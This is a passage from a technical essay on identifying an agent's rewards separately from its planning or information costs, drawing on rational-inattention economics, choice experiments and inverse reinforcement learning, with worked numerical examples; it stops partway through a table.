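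A modest assumption about the form of the cost can also determine the order of the options' rewards. Suppose the cost stays the same when two options swap their probabilities, which rules out any default leaning towards one of them. If the agent takes a more often than b, then a must be at least as good as b. Otherwise the agent could swap their probabilities and get more reward at the same cost. This argument needs only one level of difficulty, but the assumption has to be true. It is false in the pension example, where an observer who relied on it would conclude from the sixty-page choices that C is better than B.

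### A known form, and the price of a wrong one

Ratios of reward gaps require more knowledge of C. Let C_a(p) be the marginal cost of option a, which is the rate at which the planning cost rises as the agent takes a more often. By the same reasoning as for the divergence, any two options that the agent sometimes takes satisfy

u(a) − u(b) = λ_d·(C_a(p_d) − C_b(p_d)).

An observer who knows C completely can calculate the bracket for every pair of options. Dividing one pair's equation by another's removes λ_d and gives the ratio of the reward gaps, even from a single condition. If she knows C except for a default that adds an unknown constant to each option's marginal cost, she can remove the constants by subtracting one condition's bracket from another's before dividing. This generalizes the log-odds method. She subtracts log-odds when the cost is the divergence, because its marginal cost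 depends on the logarithm of the option's share, but other costs require subtracting a different quantity.

Suppose that the true cost is quadratic, with a uniform default over three options:

C(p) = ½·Σ (p(a) − 1/3)².

The marginal cost of a is now p(a) − 1/3, so the reward gap between two options is proportional to the difference between their shares. Suppose the rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the cost weights are 1 and 2, so the inverse weights are 1 and 0.5.

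| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Choice share, easy (λ = 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Choice share, hard (λ = 2) | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| Change in log-odds against C | 0.470 | 0.234 | |
| Change in share minus C's share | 0.150 | 0.050 | |

Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the planning cost is a divergence from a default. She divides 0.470 by 0.234 and concludes that A's advantage over C is about twice B's advantage over C. The correct ratio, from the last row, is 3. More data from these two conditions would make her more confident in the wrong answer, because a divergence with a suitable default fits all the shares exactly.

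A third condition could expose the error. Suppose planning becomes so hard that the agent takes each option a third of the time. Subtracting the log-odds in this condition from those in the λ = 2 condition gives a ratio of 2.6, but the ratio from the two easier conditions was 2.0. The two ratios would agree if the cost were a divergence and the rewards and default stayed the same.

Assuming the wrong form of the planning cost can even reverse the inferred preference. For example, an agent whose cost is still quadratic might by default take A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each, with rewards of 0.25, 0.20 and 0. In the hard condition it takes A 65 per cent of the time and B 22.5 per cent, and in the easy condition it takes A 70 per cent and B 25 per cent. Both shares rise at C's expense as the task gets easier, but the ratio of A to B falls from 2.89 to 2.80, so the log-odds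 method ranks B above A although the agent prefers A.

An observer who is unsure of the cost's form can allow for several possible forms. In *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026), the cost is a weighted combination of a fixed, finite list of known functions, and the data identify the rewards and the weights together if a rank condition holds. The condition ensures that no change in the rewards can be offset by a change in the cost over the range of choice probabilities in the data.

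In the quadratic example, suppose the observer knows that the default is uniform and that the cost is some mixture of the divergence and the quadratic. For each possible mixture, she can calculate the ratio of the reward gaps in each condition. The pure divergence gives 2.3 in the easy condition and 2.6 in the hard one, so it cannot be right. Only the pure quadratic gives the same ratio, 3, in both conditions. But if the true cost is not one of these mixtures, she may still get a wrong answer.

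Knowing the form of the cost does not by itself let the observer check it. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) studies an agent that incurs a cost to learn about its options, and an analyst who knows exactly what learning costs but not what the agent wants. Any feasible pattern of choice from a single menu is optimal, or arbitrarily close to optimal, for some rewards, so the analyst can test the assumed cost only if the agent also chooses from other menus. For a broad class of smooth costs, the analyst can infer the rewards from choices on one long menu, and then often predict what the agent will choose when some of the options are missing.

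### Varying the options instead of the difficulty

Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Identification With Additively Separable Heterogeneity*, show how to learn about rewards without specifying the cost, by changing the options while keeping the difficulty fixed. Allen's *Essays on Identification* (2017) contains an earlier version of the argument, also written with Rehbeck. Each option needs a characteristic that affects only that option's reward, such as the yearly payment from plan A or the fee for plan B.

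The method relies on a symmetry: the effect of A's reward on B's choice share equals the effect of B's reward on A's share. This follows from how the rewards affect the highest net value the agent can achieve, where net value is expected reward minus planning cost. If A's reward rises by a small amount, this highest net value rises by that amount times A's share, because the agent receives the increase whenever it takes A. The choice shares are therefore the slopes of the highest net value with respect to the rewards. The two effects are equal because they are the same second derivative taken in different orders. Slutsky symmetry is a similar result in economics for prices and demand.

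For example, suppose a small rise in A's yearly payment lowers B's share by 4 percentage points per $100, and a small cut in B's fee lowers A's share by 2 points per $100. A small increase in A's reward lowers B's share by as much as an equal increase in B's reward lowers A's share. So a dollar added to A's payment must be worth twice as much to the agent as a dollar cut from B's fee. The planning cost affects both numbers equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. Repeating the comparison at different payments and fees shows how each one affects the reward.

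The characteristics must vary continuously and over a wide range, and a change in one option's appeal must affect how often the agent takes the others. The original result also assumes that everyone in the population has the same reward functions for the characteristics, although people may differ in other ways. A follow-up paper, *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020), lets people weigh the characteristics differently, again without assuming a known rule that turns rewards into choices.

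Allen and Rehbeck identify the reward functions up to a common scale and a shift that can differ for each option. So in the pension example, an observer who leaves the cost unspecified cannot separate liking C from taking it by default. With their method, the observer can learn how much an extra $100 from A matters compared with a lower fee for B, but not whether the agent prefers A to B as the plans stand. Varying the difficulty can recover the reward gaps between the existing plans, but only if the observer knows the form of the cost.

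### Tests that take the rewards as known

Since only the ratio of reward to cost weight affects choices, raising the prize tenfold while leaving the task unchanged has the same effect in the model as dividing the cost weight by ten. This is useful because an experimenter can control the size of a prize much more precisely than the difficulty of a task. It also connects this problem to research on whether people pay attention as if they were weighing its benefits against some cost.

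In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014), the observer knows the agent's rewards and initial beliefs, and sees how often it takes each action in each state of the world. The cost of information can take any form. Caplin and Dean prove that some such cost explains the choices if and only if two conditions hold. The agent must always take the best action given what it has learned, and swapping what it learned between problems must not raise the total reward across them.

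One of their examples violates the second condition. There are two equally likely states. In the first problem, the correct action pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the agent is right two-thirds of the time in each state. In the second problem, the correct action pays 10 in both states, and the agent is right three-quarters of the time. Its expected rewards are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If it had used its more accurate information in the first problem, where the rewards are larger, and its less accurate information in the second, the total would have been about 17.9. The agent would have gathered the same information overall, at the same total cost, so no cost function can explain its choices.

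The same reasoning gives the inequality for an unknown cost with a changing weight, u·(p_e − p_h) ≥ 0. Swapping the agent's choices between the easy and hard conditions must not make the agent better off overall. But Caplin and Dean use known rewards to test for a cost and bound it, whereas here the observer wants to find the rewards.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a 2025 monograph, uses Caplin and Dean's conditions as linear inequalities in which both the rewards and the information cost are unknown. The monograph acknowledges that this makes the test much weaker. Any behavior satisfies the inequalities if the agent is assumed to be indifferent between all outcomes and learning is assumed to have no cost, because anything such an agent does is optimal. The monograph proposes requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin,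 which excludes this trivial solution. But multiplying all the rewards and costs by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so requiring a larger margin does not narrow down the relative rewards. The method also holds the cost fixed while the rewards change, which is the reverse of varying the difficulty.

### Do people behave as if they had a Shannon cost?

The Shannon cost is the usual name for the information cost in Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested it on students in New York. In the most relevant experiment, 52 people looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and decided whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could get the answer right by counting, as Dean and Neligh explain in a 2017 version of the paper. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point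 added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Each person faced each reward 50 times. Paying in chances of a prize avoids guessing how much more people value $40 than $20.

If people weigh reward against any fixed cost of attention, their accuracy should not fall as the reward rises. Accuracy rose from 67 per cent at 5 points to 75 per cent at 95 points, and 81 per cent of participants showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. These results support the idea that some cost function describes most people's behaviour, although the test was easy to pass.

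The Shannon cost makes a much sharper prediction, that the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward. An accuracy of 67 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 0.7. At 95 points, a reward 19 times larger, the log-odds should be about 13.5, or one mistake in several hundred thousand answers, but they were only 1.1. To fit the averages, the cost weight would have to be about twelve times higher for the largest reward than for the smallest, even though the task was the same.

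Averaging over people with different costs can make the response to rewards look weaker than it is for any of them, but the same pattern appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each of one person's accuracy at two reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost predicts in 66 of them and significantly more in 8.

The log-odds method can still work when people respond weakly to rewards. Suppose the planning cost is the square of the divergence. The marginal cost of each option is then multiplied by twice the total divergence, which is the same for every option in a given condition. The observer can treat this factor as part of the unknown cost weight, and it cancels when she takes the ratio of two reward gaps. The same is true of any smooth, increasing function of the divergence that keeps the total cost convex. But if people respond weakly because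 the marginal cost is not logarithmic in the shares, she will get the wrong ratio, as in the quadratic example.

Dean and Neligh's best-fitting models use either a nonlinear function of the Shannon cost or a generalised form of entropy, and their data do not show which is right. An experiment with only two answers is badly suited to telling them apart, because the observer sees one log-odds per reward level and either form could explain a weak response.

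Another of their experiments points to a more serious problem. The number of red balls varied over a wider range, and 23 people judged whether it was above or below the midpoint. The reward for a correct answer was always the same, so the Shannon cost predicts the same accuracy for every number on the same side. But people made more mistakes for numbers close to the midpoint. If the same is true of options, the effort of comparing two pension plans depends on how similar they look as well as on how much is at stake. A single cost weight for the whole list would then be wrong. An agent that values A and B equally might still shift towards A faster when planning gets easier, because A looks less like C than B does. The log-odds method would incorrectly infer a stronger preference for A.

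Economists have proposed costs that avoid both problems. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) introduce a broad family that includes the Shannon cost. In one branch, the curvature of a single function determines how strongly accuracy responds to the stakes. In another, the modeller groups similar states together, and the agent learns first which group it is in and then about the states within that group. These costs can fit behaviour better, but an observer who uses them to infer rewards must also know or estimate the curvature or the groups. Dean and Neligh also reject costs proportional to Shannon entropy in the version of their paper published in 2023.

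Dean and Neligh also found evidence that people adjust their attention, which matters because random noise can produce the same choice rule as a planning cost. In their first experiment, 28 people could take a safe option worth 50 points or a risky one that was slightly better in state 1 and worse in state 2. In state 1, they took the risky option 28 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added a third option that paid 100 points in state 2 and nothing in state 1. This gave people a strong reason to find out which state they were in, and they now took the original risky option 56 per cent of the time in state 1. If fixed random noise in the options' values caused people's mistakes, adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular.

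### Do people know what an easier task is worth?

All the results so far assume that the agent chooses its level of planning optimally, given the cost. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tested a closely related assumption, that people know how much an easier task is worth to them. The test works for any form of the cost.

Suppose success pays r dollars and the agent succeeds with probability P_d in condition d. If r rises by a dollar, the agent's net value rises by about P_d dollars, because the agent already plans optimally and slightly adjusting its effort makes almost no difference. The value of moving from the hard condition to the easy one should therefore rise by about P_easy − P_hard dollars. If success is 20 percentage points more likely in the easy condition, each extra dollar of reward should add about 20 cents to what the agent would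 pay to switch. A fixed liking or dislike for the easy condition does not affect this increase.

In one experiment, 1,465 people looked at images of 100 simple sums and judged whether more were correct or incorrect. Some could pay for a version with 10 sums, which raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. Others could pay for a version in which the majority made up 95 per cent of the sums instead of 60 per cent, which raised accuracy by 26 points. Each extra dollar of reward should therefore have added about 19 cents to what people would pay for the shorter task and 26 cents for the clearer one. In the first round, it added 10 cents for the shorter task and had no detectable effect for the clearer one. After people had tried both the hard and easy versions, it added 3 cents in each case. The decline for the shorter task occurred mainly among people whose feedback showed they had done at least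 as well on the long version. They seem to have given too much weight to a few lucky results.

Another experiment offered 2,306 people a bonus for completing a survey days or weeks later, and asked how much they would pay for reminder emails. Reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4 and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. If people had valued the reminders correctly, an extra dollar of bonus would have added 29 cents to what they would pay at the lower bonuses and 16 cents at the higher ones, but it added 7 and 2 cents. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 per cent. In a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni on a coding course, people also seemed to undervalue a planning tool, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they valued it correctly.

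These people were choosing between tasks, not deciding how hard to think during one. Someone who underestimates the value of a clearer form might still plan sensibly once she has it. She might also misjudge the overall cost weight and plan optimally for the wrong weight. As long as she still treats the easier condition as easier, this would not harm the log-odds method, because the weight cancels from the ratio even if it is wrong. But if she misjudges how the cost rises with more planning, or sets her effort by habit, her choices do not balance marginal reward against marginal cost, and the equation that links reward gaps to choice shares no longer holds.

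*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) provides evidence on planning within a task from millions of online chess moves. Thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones. Highly skilled players thought until the marginal benefit equalled the marginal cost, while less skilled players thought for too long. Players also departed further from the optimum when they had less time. This is a problem for an observer who uses deadlines to make planning harder, because planning may be optimal in her easy condition but not in her hard one. The change in choices between the two would then reflect both a higher planning cost and worse decisions about how long to think.

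## What if the cost depends on the reward, or the default changes with difficulty?

The results so far subtract planning cost from reward and assume that the cost doesn't depend on the reward. But someone whose life savings depend on a pension choice may be too nervous to concentrate, and someone who cares a lot about her old age may find the terms less tedious to read. In both cases the effort of thinking depends on the reward, so the assumption of separability is false. The log-odds method also requires the agent's default to stay the same when difficulty changes, but in Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention the default changes too.

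### Costs that depend on the stakes

Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, gives an invented example of choices that fail Caplin and Dean's test for a fixed cost, and so contradict separability. An agent is right three-quarters of the time when the reward for a correct answer is 10, but only two-thirds of the time when it is 20. The extra accuracy is worth 0.83 at the lower reward and 1.67 at the higher one, yet the agent makes the effort only at the lower reward. No fixed planning cost can explain this, but a cost that depends on the reward can, provided the cost of the extra accuracy at least doubles when the reward doubles.

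Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck (2020), in *Costly information acquisition*, study agents whose costs are not simply subtracted from their rewards. The cost may combine with the reward in a nonseparable way or multiply it, or the agent may face a limit on what it can learn. For each case they characterise the choices the agent could make, so the models still rule out some behaviour without assuming additive costs. Their framework allows for an agent that loses an unknown amount of time while gathering information.

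Delay is a useful case because it breaks separability and yet leaves the log-odds method intact. Suppose that thinking takes time in proportion to the divergence, and that the reward shrinks at a constant rate while the agent thinks. The agent then maximises

exp(−λ_d·D(p‖q))·Σ p(a)·u(a).

At the best probabilities, moving a sliver of probability from b to a must raise expected reward by the same percentage as the extra delay lowers it. If U_d is the expected reward in condition d, this gives

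log(p_d(a)/p_d(b)) = log(q(a)/q(b)) + (u(a) − u(b))/(λ_d·U_d).

The agent behaves as if its cost weight were λ_d·U_d, which is a single number for the whole list and so cancels from the ratio of two reward gaps just as λ_d did. In the pension example, suppose an agent has this kind of cost, with weights of 0.415 for the one-page table and 1.19 for the sixty pages. It makes exactly the same choices as the original agent, so the observer still finds the correct ratio of 3 to 1. Her only mistake is to think that planning is twice as hard with the sixty pages, when the true weight is almost three times as large.

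A limit on planning is just as harmless. Matějka and McKay point out that only the marginal cost of information at the agent's optimum affects its pattern of choice in a given problem, and a binding limit has a marginal cost too. Nervousness that raises the cost of all thinking about the pension is harmless too, because it multiplies the cost weight for every plan by the same factor.

These agents respond differently from the original one when the observer changes the rewards. Under a fixed limit or a proportional loss from delay, multiplying every reward by ten has no effect on choices, so the observer cannot scale up the rewards as a substitute for making the task easier. Under delay, even a bonus that the agent receives whatever it chooses changes its behaviour, because delay reduces the value of the bonus too. Adding 3 to the reward for every pension plan would make the delayed agent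 hurry so much that A's share with the one-page table fell from 75 to 48 per cent. An agent with separable costs would ignore the bonus, so adding one is a simple way to tell the two agents apart.

### Costs that depend on each option's reward

The log-odds method fails when the reward affects the cost of some options more than others. Let g(a) be the extra effort of settling on option a because of what a is worth. It is positive if a valuable outcome is distracting and negative if caring about the outcome makes the effort easier. The planning cost becomes

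λ_d·D(p‖q) + Σ p(a)·g(a).

Two lines show what happens to the inference:

log(p_d(a)/p_d(b)) = log(q(a)/q(b)) + ([u(a) − g(a)] − [u(b) − g(b)])/λ_d,

inferred ratio = ([u(A) − g(A)] − [u(C) − g(C)]) / ([u(B) − g(B)] − [u(C) − g(C)]).

The observer infers the reward u minus the extra effort g, instead of the reward itself. If g is proportional to u, this only rescales the rewards. But suppose distraction grows with the square of the reward, so that g(a) = 0.1·u(a)². With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the inferred ratio of the first two is 2.1/0.9, or about 2.3, instead of 3. If caring about the reward reduces the effort by the same amounts, the ratio is about 3.5. If distraction is four times as strong, A, the plan with the highest reward, appears to be the worst.

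Adding more levels of difficulty cannot reveal this error, because an agent with rewards u(a) − g(a) and a separable cost makes the same choices as the actual agent at every level.

The error depends on how the extra effort varies with difficulty. If the effort grows in proportion to λ_d, it adds the same amount to the log-odds in every condition and cancels out along with the default. If the agent is distracted only in the hard condition, the error has the opposite sign from the one caused by constant distraction. The agent avoids A when planning is hard, and its return to A when planning gets easier makes its preference for A look stronger than it is. With g(a) = 0.1·u(a)² in the sixty-page condition and no distraction in the table condition, the inferred ratio is 3.5, compared with 2.3 under constant distraction of the same size.

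To look for effects like these, the observer has to vary the rewards. She could keep difficulty fixed and raise A's reward in equal steps, for instance by adding chances to win a prize. If costs are separable, the cost is a divergence and the default is fixed, each step changes A's log-odds by the same amount. If the changes are unequal, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the observer can't tell which. Dean and Neligh's participants responded too weakly to larger prizes, which is therefore evidence against the three assumptions taken together.

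### When the agent sets its own default

In Matějka and McKay's model, the default q_d(a) is how often the agent expects to take option a on average across the possible states of the world, each of which gives every option some reward. That average depends on what the agent investigates, which in turn depends on the cost weight. Subtracting the log-odds in condition 2 from those in condition 1 therefore leaves an extra term:

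change in log-odds = (u(a) − u(b))·(1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2) + log(q_1(a)/q_1(b)) − log(q_2(a)/q_2(b)).

One of Matějka and McKay's examples shows how large a problem the extra term can cause. A traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. A fast bus is worth 1, a slow bus 0, and the train always 0.5. Each bus is fast with probability one half, independently of the other, so all three options are worth 0.5 on average. But at least one bus is fast with probability three quarters, so the traveller usually takes a bus. When the cost of information rises, she puts more of her attention into telling the buses apart and less into checking whether either is better than the train.

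Solving the model for cost weights of 0.5 and 1 gives the values below. The choice shares are for days when the red bus is fast and the blue bus is slow.

| | Red bus | Train | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Default, λ = 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.439 |
| Default, λ = 1 | 0.476 | 0.049 | 0.476 |
| Choice share, λ = 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.083 | 0.109 |
| Choice share, λ = 1 | 0.699 | 0.044 | 0.257 |
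| Log-odds against blue bus, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.28 | |
| Log-odds against blue bus, λ = 1 | 1.00 | −1.78 | |
| Change in log-odds | 1.00 | 1.50 | |

An observer who assumes a fixed default concludes that the train's advantage over the slow bus is one and a half times the fast bus's, so she ranks the train above the fast bus. In fact, the train's advantage is only half the fast bus's. The reward accounts for 0.50 of the train's change of 1.50, and the shift in the default accounts for the other 1.00.

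The traveller may also never choose one of the options. If the speeds of the two buses have a correlation of −0.5, for example, the traveller never takes the train once λ exceeds about 0.28, even though it is the best option one day in eight. The train's log-odds are then undefined, and the observer learns only that the train was not worth investigating.

She cannot correct for the shift with a general rule about its direction. Kristensen and Zhu show that a higher cost of information can move an option's default up or down, and that the direction can change as the cost keeps rising. As the cost grows without limit, the agent stops investigating and always takes the option it initially expects to be best. The log-odds method still works if the options look alike beforehand, because the default is then uniform at every cost weight.

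People seem to adjust what they investigate. In *Attentional Complements*, Csaba (2018) ran an online experiment in which participants could put effort into a counting task to reduce their uncertainty before a risky choice. Participants changed how they used their attention both when the cost of information changed and when the payoffs did. In the model, this kind of adjustment moves the default.

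### Comparing states within one condition

The default varies between conditions, but within a condition it is the same in every state, because the agent sets it before learning which state it is in. The observer can therefore remove it by comparing two states at the same level of difficulty. If u_s(a) is the reward for option a in state s, then

log-odds in state s − log-odds in state t = ([u_s(a) − u_s(b)] − [u_t(a) − u_t(b)])/λ_d.

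Suppose the observer compares days when only the red bus is fast with days when both buses are slow. The red bus gains 1 in reward and the train gains nothing, so the log-odds of the red bus against the train differ by 1/λ_d, which is 2 in the easy condition and 1 in the hard one. A fast bus is worth the same to the traveller in both conditions, so the observer can conclude that the cost weight is twice as large in the hard condition. If the observer repeats this with another change in rewards, the ratio should again be 2. If it isn't, either the rewards changed with difficulty or the model is wrong in some other way.

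This repair requires more data than the original method. The observer has to know which state the agent is in, although the agent must find out for itself. In the pension example, she could vary a payout rule on page 40 of the terms without telling people which version they have. She also has to keep the agent's beliefs about the possible versions the same, or the default would differ between the states she compares.

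It also identifies only how much the agent gains when a bus is fast instead of slow, not how much the agent prefers the train to a slow bus. The train's reward never varies, so the observer cannot tell its effect apart from that of a default that favours the train.

She can fill this gap by measuring the default if the agent's beliefs are correct, because the default is then the agent's average choice share over all the states, weighted by how often they occur. The train's average share is 12.2 per cent in the easy condition and 4.9 per cent in the hard one. Subtracting the log-odds of the average shares from those in the table leaves 1.0 and 0.5 for the train against the slow bus. These values equal a reward gap of 0.5 divided by each condition's cost weight. She has to calculate the averages separately for each condition. Ortega and Stocker pooled answers from all their time limits, which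 is right for a fixed default but not for one that the agent adjusts.

This last step fails when the agent has wrong beliefs. A traveller who wrongly thinks the buses are nearly always fast sets her default to suit that belief, so her actual average choices differ from the ones she expected to make.

### Unknown and mistaken beliefs

Kristensen and Zhu work out how much an analyst can learn when she does not know the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. They divide the observed variables into three groups. The first contains what the agent knows about the options before investigating, such as a price. The second contains features that affect payoffs but have to be discovered by the agent. The third contains variables that affect only the cost of information, such as task difficulty. For the pension, examples from the three groups might be the fee on the front page, the payout rules in the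 small print and the number of pages.

The total payoff is the sum of a known part and an uncertain part. Kristensen and Zhu assume that the agent's beliefs about the uncertain part do not depend on the known part or on the cost of information. Each component may also contain something the analyst does not observe, such as one person's dislike of a particular insurer or another's quickness with figures. All the observed variables must be independent of these unobserved differences. If quick readers tended to receive longer documents, for example, the analyst would confuse the effect of length with the effect of ability. Assigning documents at random would prevent this.

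Their main positive result applies when there are no unobserved differences. The agent must have at least three options and sometimes take each of them, and each option must have a discoverable feature that affects only its own payoff and varies over a wide enough range. The analyst can then recover how the discoverable features affect payoffs and how the cost weight varies with difficulty, without knowing the agent's beliefs and even if those beliefs are wrong. Wrong beliefs change the default and what the agent investigates, but once the state is fixed, the choice probabilities still follow the same rule, so the beliefs drop out together with the default.

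The proof first recovers the payoffs from the symmetry between options that Allen and Rehbeck use, and then finds the cost weight from the change in log-odds between two states, as in the traveller example. The analyst has to fix a zero and a unit, so she sets the payoffs to zero at one reference point and the effect of one feature of one option to 1 there. For the pension, the unit could be the value of an extra dollar a year from plan A. This choice also settles the sign of the rewards, because it assumes that the agent likes money. The analyst can then infer which condition is harder without knowing it in advance.

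The features that the agent already knows are much harder to value, because they affect its choices partly through the default. If the analyst knows the agent's beliefs, even mistaken ones, she can calculate the default that any given payoffs would produce and use this to infer the payoffs. If she does not, she has to assume that the effects of an option's own features and of features common to all the options combine in a restricted way. She must also assume the effect of a known feature separately for every option. For instance, she would have to assume how much a dollar off A's fee matters compared with a dollar off B's, which is the kind of comparison she wanted to learn about. Kristensen and Zhu call this "a very weak identification result". Once she knows those payoffs, though, she can also recover the agent's beliefs.

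### Pooling choices from different people

Unobserved differences between people undermine some of these results but not others. The log-odds formula for the cost weight no longer works, because the analyst sees choice shares averaged over people, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Suppose half of a population has a cost weight of 0.5 and half has a weight of 2, and everyone chooses between two options with a uniform default. When the better option is worth 1 more than the other, 75 per cent of people take it, which implies a cost weight of 0.90. When it is worth 2 more, 86 per cent take it, which implies a weight of 1.12. The estimated weight rises with the stakes even though each person's weight stays the same.

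With such differences, Kristensen and Zhu can recover the cost function only up to a constant, and only if the analyst already knows part of it. When beliefs are unknown, they can recover the payoffs from known features if the beliefs are close enough to the truth, but they have no general result. They see little hope of recovering the beliefs.

The analyst can still identify the payoffs from discoverable features with the same normalisations, and often over a wider range, because variation between people gives more options some chance of being chosen. For an observer who cares about rewards and not planning costs, this is the more valuable half of the original result. She can also avoid the problem by watching a single agent choose many times, if its tastes and abilities stay the same.

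### Knowing which variable belongs where

All of these results assume that the analyst observes every relevant variable and knows which of the three groups it belongs to. Kristensen and Zhu describe this assumption as strong. They know of no research on how to sort the variables using the data, and they leave the question open.

Misclassifying a change in reward can lead to a large error in its estimated value. Suppose the railway announces an improvement that raises the train's reward from 0.5 to 0.6. With a cost weight of 0.5, the direct effect on the train's log-odds is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. But the traveller hears about the improvement before she investigates, so her default share for the train also rises, from 12 to 42 per cent. In total, the train's log-odds against a slow bus rise by 1.85. An analyst who wrongly assumes the traveller has to discover the improvement will value it at 0.93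 instead of 0.1.

Varying the difficulty can change more than the planning cost. If people take sixty pages of terms as a sign that the insurer has something to hide, the number of pages affects their beliefs as well as the effort of reading. If they dislike dealing with an insurer that sends so much paper, it also affects their payoffs. Comparisons within one condition are safer than comparisons across conditions because the number of pages stays the same.

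Other strategies avoid part of this problem by assuming more about what the agent knows. Csaba assumes that the analyst and the consumer start with the same information. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a rational inattention discrete choice model*, assumes that beliefs are correct and that people do not differ in unobserved ways in their beliefs or information costs. As Kristensen and Zhu explain, Wang's method relies on cases where the cost of information approaches zero. There the agent knows what each option is worth, and economists can apply existing methods for fully informed choices. This is close to making a task so easy that thinking no longer matters. It needs data from tasks that easy, whereas Kristensen and Zhu's method works at ordinary levels of difficulty.

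### Choices made before any thinking

Another way to separate reward from planning cost is to ask the agent to choose between sets of options before it has investigated any of them. *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs* (de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues, 2017) calls these sets menus. The agent picks a menu, gathers information and then takes one option from the menu. A menu with a single option requires no planning, so choices between such menus reveal the agent's rewards and initial beliefs without being affected by planning costs. The value of a larger menu also depends on the planning cost the agent expects.

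Suppose reward is measured in dollars and an agent can bet on which of two equally likely states is true. To find the cost of being right 75 per cent of the time, the observer asks how much the agent would pay for the bet at various prizes. With an $11 prize, being right 75 per cent of the time would earn $8.25 on average. If the agent would pay only $6.94 for that bet, the thinking must cost at least $1.31, because otherwise the agent would pay more. Each prize gives a lower bound on the cost in this way.

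| Prize | Average winnings at 75% accuracy | Most the agent would pay | Lower bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.75 | $2.81 | $0.94 |
| $11 | $8.25 | $6.94 | $1.31 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $14.34 | $0.66 |

The agent in this table has a divergence cost with a weight of $10, and its true cost of 75 per cent accuracy is $1.31. de Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest lower bound over all possible menus equals the cost, whatever its functional form. They assume that learning nothing has zero cost, that more information never costs less, and that the cost function is convex. These assumptions don't restrict behaviour, because any agent that fits the general model also fits a version of it with such a cost function.

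The same data show which of two conditions is harder. If the cost weight were $20 instead of $10, the agent would pay only $6.25 for the bet with the $11 prize. In general, if rewards and beliefs are the same, an agent with lower costs is more willing to choose a menu over a fixed option.

The model still assumes that costs are additive, but choices between menus can test this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses from a menu or receives a fixed outcome, and the agent must do its thinking before the toss. If costs are additive, changing the fixed outcome never changes which of two menus the agent prefers. But an agent that loses part of its reward through delay may switch to a menu that needs less thought when the fixed outcome is valuable, to avoid waiting.

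For the pension problem, menus have two drawbacks. First, what an agent would pay for plan A before reading the terms reflects what it expects A to be worth, not how it would value A if it understood the terms. Second, the method relies on people predicting how hard they will find a choice. The participants in Bronchetti and colleagues' experiments undervalued easier tasks and reminders, so an observer who inferred their planning costs from their willingness to pay would misjudge those costs.

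## Does the method still work when the agent plans many steps ahead?

In the examples so far, the agent makes one choice and gets its reward. Many choices also affect what the agent can do next. Suppose a worker has one of two jobs. Each year he gets a reward of 1 in the good job or 0 in the bad one, and decides whether to stay or apply for the other job. Applying always succeeds but reduces his reward by 1. He values a reward next year at 90 per cent of the same reward this year. If he didn't think about the decision, he would be equally likely to stay or apply.

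The agent applies for jobs in 52 per cent of the years he spends in the bad job when planning is hard (a cost weight of 2), and in 60 per cent when it is easier (a cost weight of 1). He dislikes applying and does it for the sake of later years, but an observer who treated each year as a separate choice would conclude from these rates that he enjoys it.

The usual model of such problems is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the two jobs), a set of actions (stay or apply), dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a discount factor γ (here 0.9), and a reward u(s,a) for taking action a in state s. The value V(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards minus discounted planning costs that the agent can achieve from state s onwards.

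The agent follows the same choice rule as before, except that it now compares u(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)], the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state s′. Most papers describe this agent as entropy-regularised, meaning it gets a bonus for choosing randomly. If every state has the same number of actions, this bonus is equivalent to a divergence cost with a uniform default.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

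If p(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, rearranging the choice rule for a uniform default gives

u(s,a) = λ·log p(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)],

apart from a constant. The observer can see p but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that she can put any function of the state in place of V. Each function gives exactly one set of rewards, and the observed behaviour is optimal for those rewards. With n states, n numbers therefore remain free, even if she knows the dynamics, the default and the cost weight.

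All these sets of rewards are related by potential shaping, which turns u into

u(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)],

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Shaping works like a loan at a fair rate of interest. The agent gives up γ·Φ(s′) now and gets Φ(s′) back at the next step, which is worth γ·Φ(s′) now. Each repayment cancels the previous loan, so no plan becomes better or worse relative to another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping is also the only ambiguity when states and actions are continuous, apart from rewards for situations the agent never encounters.

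For the worker, a potential of −10 for the good job and 0 for the bad one gives the rewards on the right.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
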